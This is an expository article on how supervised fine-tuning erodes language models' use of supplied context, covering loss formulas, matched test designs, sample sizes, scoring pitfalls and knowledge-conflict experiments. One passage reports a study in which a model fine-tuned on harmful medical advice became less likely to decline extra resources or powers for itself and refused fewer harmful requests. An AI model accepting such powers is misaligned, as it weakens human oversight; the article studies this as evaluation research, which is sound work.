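# Loss of context-sensitive capabilities in supervised fine-tuning of language models

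## What context-sensitive capabilities are and how fine-tuning changes them

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further on example prompts, each paired with the response they want. This makes the model easier to direct, but it can also change how much its answers depend on the rest of the prompt beyond the request itself, such as a pasted document, a few worked examples, a description of the reader, or a hint that the question falls outside the model's intended use. Context-sensitive capabilities are abilities that depend on this kind of material. A model can lose some of them in fine-tuning while its scores on standard benchmarks keep rising, so a developer who checks only the benchmarks will miss the loss.

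### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers, often billions, that determine its behaviour) so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. The result is called a base model. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) describes how base models such as GPT-3 could solve a new task from a few examples in the prompt but could not follow arbitrary instructions without further training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) ran base models on multiple-choice tests and had to set explicit stopping points, because the models sometimes answered one question and continued into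 the next.

SFT keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. Call the request x, the context c and the response y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ. The model is then a probability distribution p(y | x, c), and the SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response tokens given the prompt:

L = −[ log p(y₁ | x, c) + log p(y₂ | x, c, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, c, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token at probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one at 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the examples. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the same loss with an explicit target, which assigns probability 1 to the token in the example and 0 to every other token.

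Developers usually compute the loss only on the response tokens, because the model should learn to produce the reply rather than predict the user's question, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, likewise left the supporting documents out of the loss when they trained models on examples that contained them. The context c therefore enters the formula only as input that the model may use to predict the response y, and no term compares y with the response that a different context would have required.

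In a chat assistant, the prompt also has a fixed layout, called the chat template. Special markers label each stretch of text as system, user or assistant. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the system text holds standing information, such as the date, or instructions that patch the model's behaviour. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so whatever the model writes next is the reply. SFT examples contain these markers too, so a habit the model picks up in fine-tuning can become tied to them.

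Attention is the step in the model that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each new token, the model gives the tokens before it weights that add up to one, then mixes their contents in those proportions. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, describe a balance between attention to the user's tokens, which keeps the answer consistent with the supplied material, and attention to the reply so far, which keeps the answer consistent with itself.

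### General and narrow fine-tuning

General SFT uses a broad mix of instructions to turn a base model into an assistant. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the original experiment, which used 62 datasets with up to 30,000 examples from each, or roughly a million pairs in all. The experimenters held back one type of task and tested the model on it without examples, to see whether it had learned to follow instructions or only to do the tasks it had practised. Fine-tuning improved performance on new types of task, except apparently in small models, perhaps because the training tasks used up all their capacity.

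Narrow SFT trains a model on one task or domain, such as competition mathematics or a company's new product facts. It often starts from a model that is already an assistant. The parent model is the model a run starts from, whether a base model or an assistant, and testers have to compare the fine-tuned model with it. A narrow run can produce a model that is very good at its task but ignores everything else in the prompt.

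### What counts as sensitivity to context

Context sensitivity is the degree to which the output y changes appropriately when the context c changes and the request x stays the same. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They ask a model for the capital of France, once with nothing else in the prompt and once after the sentence "The capital of France is London." Paris is the answer stored in the model's weights, and London is the answer given in the context. If the model answers Paris both times, its output is not sensitive to the added sentence.

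Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wanted. A novelist inventing an alternate history wants the answer London, while a pupil who has pasted in incorrect notes wants Paris, preferably with a correction. In their experiments, Minder and colleagues tell the model whether to ignore the context or rely only on it, but ordinary prompts rarely include such an instruction. In their more realistic example, how much the model should rely on a newspaper opinion piece depends on the question. It should rely heavily on the article when asked for its main argument, but draw more on prior knowledge when asked for criticisms of that argument, because the columnist may be wrong.

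More sensitivity to context is not always better. Minder and colleagues list misinformation, irrelevant passages and attempts to override a model's built-in behaviour among the things a model should resist. Some researchers aim for "situated faithfulness", in which the model trusts the context when trust is warranted; *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) places this in a wider line of work that treats reliance on context as something to tune. Rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning should leave the answer unchanged, and *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) counts stability under paraphrase as robustness. If a test shows only that outputs vary less with the prompt after fine-tuning, the change could be damage or an improvement. To judge whether a model responds appropriately to context, testers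 have to decide before the test what the right change in output would be.

### Why the loss can leave context unrewarded

Many SFT examples contain no context, so they cannot teach a model to use it. Examples that do contain context can also fail to teach this, though the problem is less obvious. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek et al., 2024) illustrates it with two nearly identical training examples. In one, the context states that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. In the other, the name is Einstein. The question about Emmy can't be answered without the context, but a pretrained model can answer the one about Einstein from its parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in its weights.

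If p(y | x) is the probability the model gives the correct response when the context c is missing from the prompt, then adding the context lowers the loss by log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x). Because no probability exceeds 1, this reduction is at most −log p(y | x). If the model already gives "violin" a probability of 0.95 for Einstein without the context, using the context perfectly lowers the loss by at most about 0.05. If "violin" starts at 0.01 for Emmy, the reduction can be as large as 4.6, about ninety times as much. On the Einstein example, a model that reads the context gets nearly the same loss as one that ignores it, so training barely favors the model that reads it.

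Goyal and colleagues call the Emmy type context-critical and the Einstein type non-context-critical. In a simplified model, they find that training on the Einstein type shifts attention away from the context rather than leaving it unchanged. The model has a single attention layer and takes three tokens as input, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand", "capital", where "Bangkok" is both the context and the right answer. Each candidate answer's score is the sum of the three tokens' contributions, weighted by attention. Suppose training can change only the attention, and at least half the examples are context-critical. At the first step, the context-critical examples have high losses, so they dominate the gradient (the direction of change that lowers the loss fastest), and attention shifts towards the context. By the next step, their loss has fallen, and the non-context-critical examples contribute more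 of the gradient. Because the model already associates the familiar subjects in these examples with the right answers, such as "Thailand" with "Bangkok", they shift attention back to the subject.

That proof covers two steps in a toy network, at a suitably chosen learning rate. Its result matches the rise and later fall in context reliance that the same researchers measured in real models during general SFT. Attention to the context also rose and then fell in a real seven-billion-parameter model, but the researchers do not infer a cause from this, because in a deep network information from the context spreads into other tokens as it moves up the layers.

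The problem is hard to avoid for two further reasons. First, context-critical examples do not stay context-critical. When training can also change what each token contributes, one step on the Emmy example makes "Emmy" itself a better predictor of "violin", so the model begins to memorise the answer and needs the sentence less. Second, the early part of a long response can reveal information that the model would otherwise need from the context, because during training the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens as well as the context. If the task is to list the top scorers from a country named in the context, the first player's name may reveal the country, and the context then adds little to predicting the rest of the list.

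Similarly, a training response may not depend closely on its instruction. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, point out that one short factual answer may satisfy both "answer the question" and "summarize the passage". Such a training pair is easy to learn but gives the model little information about how its output should change when the instruction changes.

### Four behaviours

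The simplest context-sensitive behaviour is using facts supplied in the prompt. For example, a traveller pastes in an itinerary and asks for the total price of the trip. The prices are only in the itinerary, not in the model's weights. Wang and colleagues call the ability to extract and understand information provided by the user "context awareness". Using the prompt is harder when it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, for instance when an airline has since changed a baggage fee. Context reliance is how often the model answers from the prompt in such a conflict.

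A model can also learn from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. A shop that sorts customer messages into four categories might paste in a dozen sorted messages and ask the model to sort the next one. If only the shop knows what the category names mean, the model has to work out the rule from the examples.

Adapting to a person or style has no single correct answer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who supplies samples of their writing and asks for an email in the same style. The model has to allow for many possible writing styles and use the samples to move towards this user's, even where its default email would be more polished. The researchers call this in-context steerability, which means using information in the prompt to override prior expectations and match a new person,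 style or distribution. They distinguish it from using examples to bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation, where the examples only have to indicate which task to do.

Another context-sensitive capability is following instructions and respecting limits outside the trained task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned to estimate nutrition from English descriptions of meals. It estimates better than its parent, but it also reports a carbohydrate value for the text "Hello, world!", which the parent identified as unrelated to food. In the notation above, x is the standing request to estimate carbohydrates and c is the user's text. When c doesn't describe a meal, the right output is a different kind of response, but the fine-tuned model still gives an estimate.

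### Forgetting, erased and suppressed

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since the late 1980s. In language models, it can harm robustness, reasoning and safety behaviour as well as accuracy on old tasks (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026).

How much a model forgets seems to depend heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. Harmon and colleagues counted questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it. General instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved mathematics. Narrow SFT seems to cause more forgetting. Tang and colleagues compared 19 pairs of parent and fine-tuned models in mathematics, coding and nutrition, and measured an average drop of 33.2 percentage points on general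 capabilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned assistants on new facts. Scores on instruction-following, reasoning and coding benchmarks fell by 35 points on average, and the models' answers shrank to half their former length or less. These drops are larger than Harmon's partly because Harmon's multiple-choice questions barely test whether a model can follow formats and constraints.

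Goyal and colleagues argue that the loss of context sensitivity they found is not forgetting in this sense, because reliance on context first rose, then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data, while benchmark scores kept improving.

A drop in a score also doesn't show whether fine-tuning erased an ability or suppressed it. If the ability is erased, nobody can recover it from the fine-tuned weights. A suppressed ability is still in the weights and returns when someone changes the prompt or the activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it reads. The user sees the same bad answer either way, but a new prompt format may be enough to restore a suppressed ability, while an erased one needs more training. Harmon and colleagues warn that their count of forgotten questions may include some whose answers the model still stores but no longer gives.

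Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) illustrate the distinction in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, so they knew exactly which facts it had been trained on. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new ones. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, and accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. When they did the same at the end of the fine-tuning run, it returned to 96%. Retraining alters the weights, so this is a looser test than changing a prompt. But the retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have retained those facts through fine-tuning.

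Suppression and erasure can also happen in a single run. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on new invented people. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly eroded. The researchers trace the collapse to a shift that moves all the old representations in the same direction, which blocks recall but keeps the facts distinct from one another. Subtracting the shift removed the collapse. The later erosion comes from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and do not reverse.

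Both of these experiments concern facts stored in the weights. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the use of context. They found that fine-tuned assistants got worse at retrieving a sentence from a long prompt, and that most of this loss disappeared when they removed the chat template without changing the weights.

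## Designing a test that shows the loss

To find out whether fine-tuning has made a model less sensitive to context, testers compare its scores just before and just after training, using prompts in which only the context changes. The scoring rule, the chat template or chance can also make the scores differ, so the test has to rule these out.

### The procedure

The test compares a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) saved immediately before SFT with one saved immediately after. Saving a few during training also helps, because Goyal and colleagues saw context reliance rise before it fell, and comparing only the endpoints would understate a fall from that peak. The test should use the same system prompt, sampling settings, length limit and software for every checkpoint.

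Models that can reason in writing before they answer should also be compared at the same reasoning setting. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned such a model, with nine billion parameters, on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and tested whether it would decline extra resources or powers for itself. With reasoning on, it declined about as often as a model fine-tuned on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model declined 30 percentage points less often than that comparison model. Kaplan measured dispositions rather than use of context, but a context test run with only one setting could miss a loss in the same way.

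The next step is to write the prompts in matched sets, each of which keeps the question and the instruction fixed and changes only the context. The instruction must determine which answer is right. In the invented set below, the question is which city the Prado Museum is in, and the instruction is "If there is a note and it answers the question, go by the note."

| Condition | Note in the prompt | Right answer | Likely meaning of a wrong answer |
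|---|---|---|---|
| No context | None | Madrid | The model lacks the fact, so this question cannot test a conflict |
| Supporting | "The Prado Museum is in Madrid." | Madrid | The prompt format or the scoring has gone wrong |
| Conflicting | "The Prado Museum is in Lisbon." | Lisbon | The model answered from memory |
| Irrelevant | "The Prado Museum sells tickets online." | Madrid | The note distracted the model |

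The supporting note is a weak test because the Prado is famous, so the model may know the answer without the note. The sentence about Einstein's violin has the same problem. A note about an invented museum would be a strong test. The full test needs questions about both famous and invented subjects.

*CUB* (2025), a benchmark of context use, shows one way to write such sets. Hagström, Kim and colleagues made synthetic conflicts by taking facts that an older model had memorised and swapping in a false answer. Other conflicts come from Wikipedia questions and from fact-checking claims with real evidence from the web. For the Wikipedia questions, the irrelevant context is the most relevant paragraph from the same article that does not answer the question, which is harder to ignore than random text. They found that many techniques for controlling context use looked better on the synthetic facts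 than on naturally occurring text, so a test should include the kinds of documents that users will paste in.

A note conflicts with a model's memory only if the model remembers a different answer. The models in CUB had each memorised at least 70% of the synthetic facts, so for some models up to 30% of the "conflicts" may not have been conflicts. The no-context condition shows what the model remembers, and testers should run it on both checkpoints because SFT can change this. They should also select the questions using one run of answers and measure the result on a fresh run. A model that samples its answers gets some right by luck, and if the selection run is also the baseline, those questions will look like losses when the model later gets them wrong.

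The score should capture the effect of adding the note. In the conflicting condition, count how often the model gives the note's answer, then subtract how often it gives that same answer with no note:

context effect = P(note's answer | note present) − P(note's answer | no note)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the parent model says "Lisbon", or its equivalent, on 78% of questions with the note and 2% without it, while the fine-tuned model does so on 61% with the note and 2% without it. SFT has then reduced the context effect by 17 points, from 76 to 59. An irrelevant note should not change the answer, so Hagström and colleagues give a point when the model repeats its no-context answer.

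The test should report each condition separately. A model that copies whatever the note contains would score perfectly on conflicting notes and badly on irrelevant ones, and the average of the two scores would look mediocre without showing why. Most of the techniques tested in CUB struggled to handle all types of context well.

Before training starts, a team should write down the largest acceptable loss in each condition, because once it has paid for a run, it will find it easy to decide that an eight-point loss doesn't matter. It should also specify how sure it needs to be, because a small test often finds no significant difference even when the loss is large. Kaplan uses an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval for the change. If the limit is a loss of 5 points, an interval from −3 to +1 passes. An interval from −9 to +1 fails,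 even though it includes zero, because a loss of 9 points is still plausible.

### How a total score can rise while context use collapses

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, 950 can be answered from memory and the other 50 require the context. Suppose SFT raises accuracy on the first group from 90% to 93% but lowers it on the second from 80% to 40%.

| Items | Share of benchmark | Before SFT | After SFT | Effect on the total |
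|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from memory | 95% | 90% | 93% | +2.85 points |
| Need the context | 5% | 80% | 40% | −2.00 points |
| All | 100% | 89.5% | 90.35% | +0.85 points |

The model now fails on most of the questions that need the context, but its overall score has gone up. With these changes in accuracy, the overall score would fall only if context-dependent questions made up more than about 7% of the benchmark.

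The same masking occurs in real runs. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) used the *CapTrack* suite to compare models before and after further training. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter model gained 0.4% on a test of general knowledge and 0.7% on one of instruction following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no change in an overall score across seven dispositions, although one of the seven had dropped by about 18 points.

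### How many items the test needs

Fifty items are enough to reveal a fall of 40 points. They would catch a fall from 80% to 70% only about one time in five. The usual formula for comparing two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of items per checkpoint:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, so an unchanged model gives a false positive one time in twenty. The 0.84 is for 80% power, so the test detects a real fall of this size four times in five. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, and n = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

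This formula assumes that the two checkpoints answered unrelated questions. In a matched design they answer the same ones, so the tester can use a paired comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that this helps because a question both checkpoints get right, or both get wrong, carries no information about which is better. Only the flips matter, meaning the questions that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the two checkpoints are equally good, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, so the tester only has to calculate how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be by chance.

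With the same error rates as above, the approximation in Kübler and colleagues' paper becomes n = 7.84 × f / δ², where n is the number of items, f is the share of questions that flip and δ is the fall in accuracy. When a fifth of the questions flip, detecting a 10-point fall takes about 157 items instead of 290. About 24 of them would be expected to go from right to wrong and 8 the other way. If the underlying accuracy had not changed, a split at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.7%. When every flip is a loss, f is only 10% and the test needs 79 items. If the two checkpoints' answers were completely unrelated, 38% would flip, and pairing would not reduce the number of items needed.

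Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of a model, which often differ from the original on less than a tenth of the questions. SFT can change far more answers than that, so the gain from pairing may be smaller. Their shortcut for reducing the number of questions is also poorly suited to SFT. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and proposed dropping the questions whose score never changed, which removed almost half of a large benchmark while keeping most of the flips. This makes sense if compression acts like noise, but SFT might push a model steadily away from the context on questions that the original always got right, and the shortcut would drop those questions.

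Several things raise the number of items required:

- Halving the loss to be detected quadruples it. If a fifth of the questions flip, a 5-point fall takes about 630 items.
- The context effect is itself a difference between two accuracies. If all four sets of answers are equally noisy and unrelated, comparing the effect across checkpoints takes about twice as many items. Invented facts avoid most of this cost, because without the note the model gets almost none of them right.
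- Rewordings of one question do not count as separate items. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question but treated the 30 original questions, not the 180 prompts, as the independent units.

Sampling several answers to each question can help a test detect smaller losses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of answers per question in its sample-size formula, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than a single answer per question would.

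This analysis requires saving the result for every item, not just the averages. The pilot study in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) did not save per-item results, so a paired test was not possible. The free program *evalci* (2026) reads per-item results directly from common evaluation software. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, which matters when a team tests four conditions on several checkpoints. When its developers reanalysed a public comparison of models, they found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

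It also helps to compare the parent with itself, to see how much its scores vary without further training. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model and found that 1.3% of its scores flipped, and up to 2.8% did with different hardware or serving software. Kaplan had 40 versions of two models answer every question twice, and two runs of the same version typically differed by about 3 points on one set of questions. A drop of that size on that set after SFT would be weak evidence of a loss.

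### False alarms

Exact-match scoring penalizes longer answers because it counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference. "Lisbon" passes, while "According to the note, the museum is in Lisbon" fails, even though both models used the note. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) warned that wordy assistants make such scores unreliable. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) scored one set of answers from a cybersecurity model in two ways. The model got 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% when answers only had to begin with the right text.

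SFT can also shorten answers, and exact match may then show a gain that isn't real. In CapTrack, SFT on legal data cut the verbosity of Llama and Gemma models by more than a third. A more forgiving scoring rule avoids both errors. Wang and colleagues checked whether the important words of the hidden sentence appeared in the first 100 tokens of the reply. A second language model can also judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. A tester who has stored the raw answers can easily score them by two rules and check whether the loss appears under both.

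Some benchmarks exclude answers from the average when the scoring program cannot read them. Berriche and colleagues found a model that scored 100% because only two of its 1,000 answers were readable and both were correct. A fine-tuned model that often replies in the wrong format could likewise score well despite a serious loss, so unreadable answers should stay in the total, and their number should be reported with the score.

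A single prompt format may favour one checkpoint over another, because a base model has had no training on chat markers and an assistant has had a great deal. In Wang and colleagues' retrieval test, for example, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant recalled 92% of the key words with its chat template and 96% without it. Technical settings can distort scores more. Berriche and colleagues examined one benchmark that cut off each response at the first line break. A reasoning model produced a line break before it reached its answer, and fixing the setup raised its score by 85.9 points.

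Running both checkpoints in more than one format and reporting the best score keeps a format problem from being mistaken for a loss of ability. Sorensen and colleagues did this with three formats for each assistant. But the best score alone can hide a problem that users will have. If the product always applies the chat template, a loss that appears only with the template still affects them. Testers should report both the best score and the score in the format users will get.

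**Likelihood scores against generated answers.** There are two common ways to score a multiple-choice question. One compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without letting it write anything. The other has the model write a reply and extracts the chosen option. Berriche and colleagues found that the two can disagree in either direction on the same benchmark:

| Model | Scored by likelihood | Scored on generated answers |
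|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% |

If a tester scores the base model by likelihood and the fine-tuned assistant on its replies, a gap of 40 points could come from the difference in scoring alone. Likelihood scores can also make a model look more sensitive to its prompt than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) put the same science questions to a Gemma 2 model in 12 formats. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored by likelihood. When a second model judged the written replies instead, the standard deviation across formats dropped from 28 points to half a point.

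On a multiple-choice test, a model can also guess an answer correctly in one run and get it wrong in the next, which looks like a loss. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these apparent losses. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, their formula attributes 2 percentage points of right-to-wrong flips to guessing. Open-ended questions about invented facts mostly avoid the problem.

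**Leaked items.** If test questions appear in the SFT data, the model can memorise the answers and no longer needs the note. For example, the parent might answer 5% of the questions correctly without the note and 85% with it, while the model trained on leaked items scores 65% and 90%. The context effect has dropped from 80 to 25 points, although the model does better than before in both conditions. A leak can also hide a real loss, because a model that has stopped using the note can still answer correctly from memory. A jump in the no-context score is a warning sign of a leak. It is safest to invent the names and facts after the training data is final, then search the data to confirm that none of them appear there.

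### Separating SFT from other training

Many studies of context use compare a public base model with the assistant its developer later released. Wang and colleagues did this with eight models, and CUB includes base and assistant versions of three sizes of Qwen 2.5. Such comparisons require no new training and cover models that people use. But a released assistant has usually had other training besides SFT. Developers often add preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two responses, or reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that score well. The gap between the base model and the assistant therefore combines the effects of every stage.

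Later training stages can also restore capabilities lost in SFT. Thede and colleagues ran SFT and a form of preference training called DPO separately and in sequence. After SFT on legal data, instruction following in Llama models fell by 13.5%, but after DPO on top, the loss was only 1.7%. Comparing only the first and last models would have missed most of the damage from SFT. Blaming preference training for a loss might well have been wrong too, because under matched conditions DPO alone caused average forgetting of 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for SFT.

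*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) separately totals the increases and decreases in a model's score on each question between successive checkpoints. Performance that the model loses and later regains, which the paper calls "recovered loss", adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels out of the overall change. If a model loses 40 correct answers during SFT and regains 30 of them during reinforcement learning, comparing the model before SFT with the model after reinforcement learning shows a loss of 10. Detecting the other 30 requires testing a checkpoint saved between the two stages.

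Testing a model before and after a single SFT run doesn't show what in the run caused the loss. The cause could be the particular data or any further training at all. Kaplan separated these by fine-tuning the same model on harmful medical advice and, in a separate run, on correct answers to the same questions for the same number of steps. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests. It refused 62% after training on harmful advice and 79% after training on correct advice, so about a third of the drop may have been unrelated to the harmful content, though the test was too small to be sure. The equivalent comparison for context use would be a second run of the same size whose examples differ only in the suspected feature, such as how many of them include a document.

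### What existing benchmarks cover

The benchmarks that developers report most often barely measure how well a model uses context. MMLU consists of four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. It mainly measures parametric knowledge, and each question is complete in itself, so a model could ignore every document a user pasted in and keep its score. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit rules about form that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, but an answer that contradicts the user's document can still pass. In MT-Bench, a strong language model grades the replies in 80 two-turn conversations. The second turn depends on the first, so the benchmark tests some use of context, but it does not test long conversations, and 80 questions are too few to detect a modest loss.

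Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, add that benchmarks built from past chats contain mostly common requests. Users often ask for a text to be "more formal and longer" and rarely for "more formal but shorter". A model that has reverted to its default behavior will do well on the first kind. They also object to single scores, which cannot show unwanted changes. When they asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to make texts harder to read, it also tended to make them more formal, which they had not requested.

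Newer suites come closer to the matched design, but each covers only part of it. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) tested fine-tuned models with supporting documents, conflicting documents and no documents, and checked that a change of input format did not explain the drop without documents.

| Suite | Context conditions | Conversations | Models compared |
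|---|---|---|---|
| Hagström and colleagues | None, supporting, conflicting, irrelevant | Single questions | Released models, including base and assistant pairs |
| Uzunoglu and colleagues | None, supporting, conflicting | Single questions | SFT runs with different training documents |
| Thede and colleagues | Supporting passages, long documents, incomplete prompts | Two or more turns | Before and after SFT, DPO or both |
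| Chang and colleagues | Requests to change some features of a text and keep the rest | Single requests | Mostly released models |
| Kaplan | No test of documents; measures dispositions | Single questions | Before and after SFT |

CapTrack has the widest coverage of the five, with 28 benchmarks and about 19,300 items. In the legal runs, SFT reduced the ability to keep track of earlier turns in a conversation by 16.6% in Llama models and 10.2% in Gemma models. Use of long documents barely changed, and comprehension of supplied passages fell only slightly. The comprehension result may understate the loss, because both benchmarks, HotpotQA and BoolQ, use Wikipedia passages that the models have almost certainly seen in pretraining. A model could answer some of the questions from memory, and since the passages rarely contradict what it learned, its scores would barely change if it relied less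 on the context.

None of these suites tests all four conditions on checkpoints from before and after the same SFT run. A developer can apply CUB's questions and scoring rule to their own checkpoints, but they will still have to write the items about their own documents and invent the facts that no model has seen.

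## Testing whether the model follows the prompt against its memory

A knowledge-conflict test gives a model a prompt that contradicts something it learned in pretraining, then checks whether the answer comes from the prompt or from memory. This is the conflicting condition of the matched design. Several teams have used it to study instruction training and mostly found that models relied less on the prompt afterward. This may not be a fault, because the prompts usually contain falsehoods.

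### One item worked through

One item written by Goyal and colleagues begins with a short passage in which an earthquake in 2030 has destroyed most of Kabul and the government of Afghanistan has moved the capital to Herat. The model then has to name the country's capital. "Herat" counts as following the context, and "Kabul" counts as answering from memory.

The scoring program searches the whole reply for each name and keeps one score for the context's answer and another for the answer from the model's memory. The scores need not add up to 100%, because a reply can contain both names. "The capital was Kabul until 2030 and is now Herat" and "Your passage has Herat, but the capital is Kabul" each raise both scores, although the first reply accepts the passage and the second rejects it. A tester should therefore read a sample of the replies that contain both names.

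Some replies contain neither name, and studies treat these differently. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, exclude them from the rate. If 30 replies in 100 follow the context, 50 follow memory and 20 do neither, context reliance is 30% if every reply counts and 37.5% by their method. The two methods would therefore give different rates for a model that starts to hedge after SFT. Du and colleagues also ask about each fact twice, once for each answer ("Is Paris the capital of France?", "Is London the capital of France?"), because some models tend to answer "no" whatever the question.

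### How context reliance changed during general SFT

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B for up to two passes through the data, using three public collections of general instructions (TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat). Every 50 training steps, they tested the model on conflict questions. They took the quotations from an existing benchmark but made the other test sets themselves because older ones had flaws. Some replaced a true name in a real passage with a false one but missed some mentions, so the passage contradicted itself. Others nearly always put the answer at the start.

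| Test set | Example | Context's answer | Memory's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of 500 real people, with details swapped | Enrico Fermi, born in Vinci in 1452, paints the Mona Lisa | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
| 400 questions about invented world events | The Afghan government moves after an earthquake | Herat | Kabul |
| Famous quotations with a new ending | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
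| Capitals | An invented history of France | Lyon | Paris |

When they trained Llama 2 on TULU, its context reliance rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. On the invented world events it rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. On the quotations it rose from 40% to 70%, then fell. Meanwhile, the model's average score on four standard benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension and reasoning kept improving. The researchers call this pattern context-parametric inversion, and they found it across all three collections and all three model families.

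Comparing only the first and last checkpoints of the TULU run would have shown a gain of about 5 points and missed a fall of about 25 from the peak. The benchmark average did not show the fall either. It includes SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, but those passages are true, so the model generally doesn't have to go against its memory to answer correctly.

Part of the early rise may come from the model learning the prompt format. Goyal and colleagues put every question in the instruction template of the training data, which the model has not learned to use before fine-tuning. The later fall needs another explanation, because by then the model has trained extensively on the template.

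### Explanations that the experiments ruled out

During fine-tuning, the model might have memorised facts that contradict the test passages. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals. Goyal and colleagues removed these, fine-tuned Llama 2 on the rest and tested it on the capitals questions. Context reliance still rose and then fell. The model had become more inclined to answer from memory, even on facts that did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

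A shortage of examples with context does not explain the fall either. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include context, and training on those alone produced the same rise and fall. So did training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. Adding an instruction to answer only from the supplied context did not prevent the fall in the TULU run. Most runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but updating all the weights gave the same pattern.

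Context reliance barely fell during training on Alpaca, and did not fall during training on SQuAD, when the researchers first removed examples that the model could already answer without their context. To find these examples, they hid the context and measured the perplexity of each response, which is low when the model can easily predict the response. They then dropped the quarter of examples with the lowest perplexity. Raising the share of training examples that include a document may therefore do little to preserve context reliance if the model has already learned what the documents contain.

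### How examples that memory can answer pull attention away

The one-layer model from Goyal and colleagues' proof makes the mechanism easier to follow. Let a be the share of attention on the context, with the rest on the subject of the question. Let C be the score that the context gives to the right answer, S the score that the subject gives it, and p the probability that the model assigns to it. One training example then pushes attention towards the context by an amount proportional to

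a(1 − a) × (C − S) × (1 − p)

The middle factor sets the direction of the push. In the Emmy example, only the context points to "violin", so C is larger than S and the push is positive. In the Einstein example, the name points to "violin" more strongly than the context does, so the push is negative. The last factor is the model's error, so an example that the model already gets right produces little push.

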